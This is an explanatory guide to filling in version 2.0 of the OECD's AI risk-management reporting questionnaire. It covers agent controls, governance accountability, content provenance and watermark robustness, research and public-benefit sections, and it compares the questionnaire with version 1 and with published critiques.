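| Topic | Section 1: finding and judging | Section 2: acting |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Whether the organisation does it (2) | Whether the test environment is secure (8) |
| Reports from outsiders | Who can send them (3) | How the organisation tracks and fixes flaws (12) |
| Bug bounties | As an incentive to disclose (4) | As part of handling vulnerabilities (12) |
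| Monitoring after release | As a source of evidence (2, 2.B) | As a way to respond to problems (13) |
| Safeguards before release | As a condition for deployment (2.A) | As practices at each stage (7, 7A) |
| AI agents | Identifying their risks (1A, 2) | Controlling them (7A, 13, 14) |

Respondents should tick a practice in every question that lists it, because someone counting ticks may look at only one question. They need to describe the practice in full only once and can refer briefly to that description elsewhere. Assessors can easily use the overlap between questions to check consistency. If a company ticks paid rewards in question 4 but no bug bounty in question 12, it may have overlooked a box, or two departments may have filled in the form without checking each other's answers.

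### What the questions on AI agents revealed

Version 1 had no question specifically about AI agents. In version 2.0, question 2 has boxes for identifying risks from agents and from interactions between them. In question 14, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agentic AI, and 14.A lists controls: limits on what an agent may do, human oversight, monitoring and logs. Organisations that have no controls yet can tick "not currently implemented".

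The OECD gives two definitions of agentic AI that do not quite match. In question 14, it means systems that can plan and act autonomously "or use tools", which could include a chatbot that searches the web. According to an endnote, the term generally refers to several coordinated agents working over extended periods. A company with a single agent would answer yes under the first definition and perhaps no under the second. Answering yes and describing the system in 7A is safer, because a reader can then apply either definition.

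*Governing agentic AI*, an OECD blog post of 1 December 2026, presented the first results. Of 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, from a few internal research agents to features across thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying agent risks, and 16 describe how their risk management covers agents throughout a system's life.

According to the OECD, only eight respondents assess the whole system as well as the model. They look at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to and the work it supports. This matters because the same model poses very different risks when it can send an email than when it can only draft one. Small size does not seem to be a barrier, since one of the eight, a company with fewer than ten employees, checks each tool for "what it could do without human action".

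The figure of eight is probably a minimum, because no question in Sections 1 or 2 specifically covers whole-system assessment and some companies may do it without having mentioned it. The figure of 20 could be too high, because ticking a box for agent risks takes little effort. All these numbers are self-reported by 26 organisations that volunteered, and companies that are proud of their controls have more reason to volunteer. The numbers are therefore a poor basis for estimating how well companies in general manage their agents.

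### The missing link between risks and safeguards

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) criticise version 2.0 for not requiring organisations to disclose which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management process without naming a single risk, and outsiders could not judge whether its safeguards were the right ones.

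The study is mainly about corporate disclosure in general. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and checked them for 24 types of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one of these risks and 71 reported safeguards, so at least three reported safeguards without acknowledging any of the risks. The companies that reported safeguards rarely tied them to a specific risk.

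Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Almost none of the 100 largest companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, which experts in a related survey rated among the risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. So companies that can choose which risks to discuss may well omit some of the most severe ones.

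This evidence is not a direct test of version 2.0. Saeri and colleagues did their main searches in January and February 2026, months before that version opened, and their sample leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also call their analysis of safeguards exploratory. Their criticism of the questionnaire is based on reading its questions, so anyone can check it.

Question 1A comes closest to refuting them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it invites examples of intolerable risk. But the examples are optional, so an organisation can fill in the required box with a general account of its thresholds, as in the thin answer above. In 7A, it has to describe its approach to risk management, but it can write only about committees and review dates. It can describe its safeguards in 2A just as generally. An organisation could list risks and matching safeguards in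 any of the three boxes, but it doesn't have to.

The criticism by Saeri and colleagues is too sweeping, because the OECD itself links safeguards to a few risks. 9.B covers safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright, question 10 covers preventing the disclosure of sensitive data, and 11.D covers insiders. A company that ticks a box there has matched a safeguard to a risk, though even a tick under 9.B does not show how exposed the company is. No question makes such a link for weapons, misalignment or fraud, so the criticism is right about the most severe risks.

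The obvious remedy is a required table of risks and safeguards, but lawyers might reduce it to standard phrases, and some companies that report voluntarily might not file at all if they had to publish a list of their own risks. Saeri and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that a company can acknowledge a risk without revealing how well prepared it is. They also suggest that every large company report on a small set of risks, plus others that depend on its sector and its role in AI.

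Respondents can already use 7A to link their risks to their safeguards, by naming their three or four most serious risks, the main safeguard for each and the evidence that it works. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, have done some of this work, because the standard requires them to list their controls and justify including or excluding each one. But the list is organised by control, so they still have to work out which risk each control is meant to reduce.

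## Answering the questions on transparency, governance, provenance, research and public benefit

Sections 3 to 7 cover what an organisation tells outsiders about its AI systems, who inside it is responsible for their risks, how it marks AI-made content, and what it contributes to research and the public. Eleven of the 17 questions are yes/no and the other six are lists of tick boxes. Each has a field underneath for text or links, where the useful evidence goes.

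*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD wrote in November 2026 that the paper analysed all 25 reports from 2025, but five of them appeared after it was published on 25 September 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications drew on the paper in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), which suggests what evidence fits each question. The guide covers version 1 and mostly reports what "many" or "some" organisations do, without counts, so its findings are a record of the first round but a weak benchmark for version 2.0.

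### What moved between the versions

| Topic | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the public about risk management policies | 4c | 15.A | Now one tick box in Section 3 |
| Statistics on how people use AI | None | 20, 20.A | New |
| Sharing information about incidents | 4e, 4f | 3, 3A–3D | Moved from Section 4 to Section 1 |
| Research on provenance | 6b | 27.C, 27.D | Moved from Section 6 to Section 5 |
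| Socio-economic and environmental risks | 6d | 29 | "Risks" became "considerations" |
| Socio-economic and environmental benefits | 7a | 29 and 31, in part | No separate question |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals | 7c, 7d | 31 | Now "societal or public benefits" |

### Public documentation (Section 3)

Question 15 combines two questions under one yes/no answer: whether the organisation publishes documentation on its systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses, and whether non-technical readers can understand it. A company that publishes only dense technical papers could answer either way, but it would do best to answer yes and leave the box for plain-language summaries in 15.A empty.

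The other boxes in 15.A include risk management policies, evaluation results and red teaming results. In version 1, the OECD asked about "details and results" of safety evaluations, but the box now refers to a "summary of results", so a single paragraph may be enough to justify a tick. The evidence is in the links that follow, and the best of these lead to a dated document about a named version of a product, such as a model card (a description of a model's abilities, tests and limits).

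Under 15.B, organisations state how often they update these documents. One option, "at or before major product releases", doesn't cover a company that publishes its model cards a few weeks after launch, so that company should describe its practice under "other". The Japanese ministry also suggests mentioning release notes and other ways of telling readers about an update.

Question 16 is about who receives the results of risk evaluations. A useful answer names the recipients, the results they get and the form in which they get them. The ministry found that in the first round, many organisations shared findings with governments and academics, but few reported sharing them with civil society groups. Version 2.0 has a single box for AI safety institutes, civil society and academic partners, so only the text in 16.A can show whether this has changed.

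Question 17 requires links to privacy policies on personal data, users' prompts and AI outputs. A general website privacy notice is a poor answer if it doesn't explain whether the company trains its models on customers' prompts and how long it keeps them. In version 1, organisations reported whether they "disclosed" such policies, while in version 2.0 they report whether they publish them. Some companies that sell to other businesses disclose the terms only in contracts, so under the new wording they should answer no. They can describe the contracts under question 19, which covers other methods of transparency.

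Question 18 covers the sources of training data. The OECD changed its wording from "does your organization provide information" to "how does your organization provide information", and the answer options range from public documents to confidential sharing. The question also covers data annotation, which means labelling examples for a model to learn from. In the first round, some organisations published a summary and gave the details only to customers under contract. The ministry advises them to state who receives the details and why they restrict access.

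According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD.AI post that summarises the 2025 paper, consumer-facing companies published model cards and company reports, while those selling to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that the OECD also linked client contracts to smaller developers. With only 20 organisations, it is hard to tell whether the type of customer or the size of the company explains the use of contracts. A firm that sells only to other firms has a good reason to use contracts whatever its size, and it will look less open than it is in a section that is mostly about public documents.

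Question 20 is new and reflects a commitment AI companies made in New Delhi to publish statistics from anonymised, aggregated usage data, "either directly or through contributions to international efforts". A chatbot company could, for example, publish the share of conversations about programming in each country. The question again combines publishing statistics with contributing to international cooperation. Since the commitment allows either route, a company that only gives data to an international project can reasonably answer yes and explain this in 20.A.

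The OECD recommends that organisations in all three roles answer question 20, but a hospital with one diagnostic tool has hardly any data on AI use by region and sector, so it can tick "not applicable". A "no" from a large provider is more informative, but it concerns the provider's help to economists, not its risk management.

### Oversight and final accountability (Section 4)

Question 21 has checkboxes for the board, executives, senior management, a governance committee and an independent advisory body. A company can tick all five without revealing who makes decisions, but in 21.A, a required text box, it must explain which bodies only advise, which ones decide and who has "final accountability for AI risk-related decisions". In version 1, the OECD asked only how AI risk management was embedded in governance and when policies were updated.

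As with release decisions under 2.A, an answer needs to do more than name a board or committee. For example, a company could write that its chief risk officer can block any release and that only the chief executive can overrule that decision, with written reasons.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a useful checklist. It requires model providers to allocate four responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026):

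- risk oversight, which roughly means supervising the whole process;
- risk ownership, or managing the risks themselves;
- risk support and monitoring, or helping the people who manage the risks and keeping watch on their work;
- risk assurance, or checking independently that the process works.

In 21.A, an organisation can name the roles responsible for managing the risks and for checking that the process works. If one person does both, the check is not independent. A company with eight employees may have no alternative, but it should say so.

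The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) reports that the Japanese telecoms company NTT has Co-Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers who lead its management of AI risks. Naming this role is more specific than referring to "senior management". But because the officers share the title, a full answer to 21.A would also explain who decides if they disagree.

According to the ministry, many organisations in the first round had added AI to their existing risk or quality management systems, and some had built separate ones. Executives often took part in decisions, with a board or committee supervising them. Some organisations also brought outside experts onto their committees. The OECD had not yet asked who made the final decisions, and these answers do not establish it.

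Question 22 is about staff training. The ministry found examples ranging from compulsory annual courses on security and privacy to hackathons and "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together. Good evidence includes who has to attend, how often and how many have completed the course. The OECD also lists confidential channels for reporting concerns as a training method, so a company that has one should describe it here, even though it is not really training.

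Question 23 is about whether the organisation keeps records of how it handles incidents. The ministry suggests describing the path from first report to closure, including how staff rank an incident's urgency, escalate it and find its cause. The records should also let someone check later what happened and prevent a repeat. Organisations may add when they must tell senior leaders or outsiders about an incident. Without this, a reader cannot tell whether serious incidents reach anyone with the power to act.

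Section 4 still has "incident management" in its title, although the questions on sharing incident information are now in Section 1. Someone comparing a company's reports across years has to compare 4e and 4f in the 2025 report with question 3 in the 2026 report. The move also affects deployers, because the OECD recommends question 23 to them but not question 3. A deployer that follows the recommendations will report how it records incidents but not whether it shares information about them.

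Question 24 covers sharing research and good practice on managing risk. An adequate answer links to a paper or names an industry group, and describes what the organisation contributed. Question 25 covers standards for risk management and governance, and overlaps with question 5 on standards for assessing risk. The great majority of first-round organisations used international standards or best practices, so a "yes" to question 25 does little to distinguish one organisation from another.

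The ministry's guide also supports the guess that Section 4's stray Action 11 label is left over from a dropped question on legal compliance. The guide's summary table, credited to the OECD's 2025 paper, lists compliance with legal frameworks among Section 4's themes.

### Visible and hidden marks (Section 5)

Question 26 is about how people find out they are dealing with AI. The options include a text notice, a spoken statement, a permanent icon and an FAQ page. A notice in the chat window is much stronger evidence than an FAQ that few users will open, so an organisation should use 26.A to explain what users see and when. In the first round, many organisations relied on disclaimers and messages inside the product.

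Version 2.0 adds a box for telling users when a system acts on their behalf, for example by making a purchase or sending a message. The box could apply to many respondents, since most organisations in the OECD's latest analysis build or deploy AI agents.

Question 26 is poorly worded for some roles. It covers systems "developed by your organization", yet the OECD recommends it to deployers, who often buy their systems. A hospital that bought its chatbot should answer for that chatbot and name the supplier. The OECD does not recommend the question to model developers, but the list has no "not applicable" box, so a company that only builds models has to explain its situation under "other".

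Question 27 is about marking or detecting the content itself. A visible mark, which the OECD calls a "manifest disclosure", is one that people can notice, such as the words "AI-generated" under a picture. A hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", is one that software reads. It can take two forms:

- **Metadata** is a record attached to a file, showing for example which tool made it. C2PA, an industry standard, adds a digital signature so that software can detect changes to the record. However, a screenshot of the picture leaves the record behind.
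- **A watermark** is a pattern in the content. In an image, software can change pixels too slightly for people to notice. In text, it can nudge the model towards certain words, so that a detector can later check whether they appear more often than chance would predict.

A company with a small visible label and a company with signed metadata, watermarks and a public detector both answer yes to question 27. The boxes in 27.A distinguish them, but a tick does not show which products or types of content the company marks. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, the company already had public tools for identifying its images and audio but gave researchers the first access to its text detector. OpenAI could accurately tick the box for detection tools, but a reader might wrongly assume that anyone can use the text detector.

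Organisations may also state in 27.D whether they have tested their marks against removal and tampering. This optional detail can matter more than anything else in the Section. OpenAI's text watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words), with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection falls to 17% when someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

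Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages, of which 100 come from the model. If the detector meets its 1% false-positive target, it flags about 80 of the model's passages and 9 human ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If students have edited the model's text and detection falls to 17%, it flags 17 of the model's passages and the same 9 human ones. About a third of the flags are then wrong, and the detector misses 83 of the model's passages. A respondent who gives such figures in 27.D lets readers judge how useful the mark is.

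Visible notices were common in the first round, but technical tools were not. The OECD (2025) found that watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials "remain limited beyond some large firms". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the use of such tools as inconsistent. The ministry reported that some companies selling to other businesses instead gave customers a dashboard for managing provenance themselves. Text marking may have spread since then, because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. OpenAI was due to start marking ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks of its October announcement.

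Only organisations that answer yes to question 27 reach question 27.C, on provenance research. An organisation that funds such research but uses no provenance mechanism has to answer no, so it has no direct place to report the research. It can still use the comment field at the end of Section 5 or describe the work under question 28.

### Safety research and wider effects (Section 6)

Question 28 lists areas of research and investment, and organisations describe their main projects in 28.A. In version 1, the areas included "bias and disinformation, fairness". The list no longer uses these words, and the closest boxes are "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity".

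The new terms are broader in some ways and narrower in others. A study of whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally is about fairness, but it may not involve the quality of the training data. The organisation can enter it under "other" and use the word "fairness" to help readers find it. For the first round, *G7 AI transparency reporting* gave bias detection, fairness evaluation and cybersecurity as its three examples of research areas. A drop in mentions of bias research in 2026 could therefore reflect the new form as much as any change in what companies do.

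Under 28.A, organisations may also state whether they publish their results, share them only with partners or keep them private. They should say which, because outsiders can examine published research and other companies can use it.

Question 29 covers socio-economic and environmental "considerations", whereas question 6d of version 1 covered research to minimise "risks". The examples now include AI adoption and productivity, as well as workforce transitions and energy use. A company could answer with a study of how much time its product saves, even though the section's title still refers to mitigating societal risks. Assessors who want to know about risks should look for work on possible harms, such as job losses, and ignore the rest.

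The environmental box has a similar problem because it includes "computational efficiency", which companies pursue anyway to save money. Reporting energy use per request before and after a change would at least show the size of the improvement.

### Education and projects for public benefit (Section 7)

Question 30 is about education that helps people understand AI. Version 1 covered AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations and impacts", but version 2.0 leaves out the impacts. Examples include school partnerships, public courses and community workshops, and organisations may add whether they prioritise underserved groups. A course that teaches customers to use the company's own product could count, so the answer should state who attends and whether the course covers AI's limitations.

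Question 31 is about projects that aim to deliver "societal or public benefits", including those with civil society groups. It replaces two questions that referred to the 17 UN Sustainable Development Goals, which cover subjects such as poverty, health and climate. Respondents can still name a goal, which makes the link to the Code clearer because Action 9 of the Code refers to the goals. Organisations in the first round reported work in healthcare, education, accessibility and climate action, and connected it to the goals.

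### Why good works are harder to judge than accountability

Question 21.A has a definite answer. A company can name the one person who has the last word on AI risk, which rules out everyone else, or say that nobody does. Readers can also check the answer against later events. If a company reports that only its chief executive can overrule the risk officer, and a product manager then does so, the report was wrong or the company broke its own rules.

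Sections 6 and 7 are easy to answer with lists, and almost any organisation has a university partnership, a training course or a charity project to include. Large companies will have longer lists simply because they run more projects. A list does not show what share of the company's effort went into these projects, whether the research made a product safer or whether anyone benefited from the course.

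The difference has more to do with how easily the answers can be checked than with honesty. Confirming that a company published a paper is often easier than finding out who really holds power in its boardroom, and the person named in 21.A may be accountable in name only. But a confirmed paper on robustness still reveals little about whether the company's own products are robust.

Organisations can make these answers more useful by giving the scale and result of each project. "Six of our 140 engineers work on robustness, and last year their tests delayed a release by three weeks" (an invented example) is better evidence than a page listing partnerships, because it shows how many engineers the company assigned to the research and that the research affected a decision. For a public course, an organisation could report how many people finished it and how much better they became at spotting an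 AI system's mistakes. An assessor scoring Sections 6 and 7 could give credit only for projects with this kind of detail, and should avoid adding those points to a risk management score.
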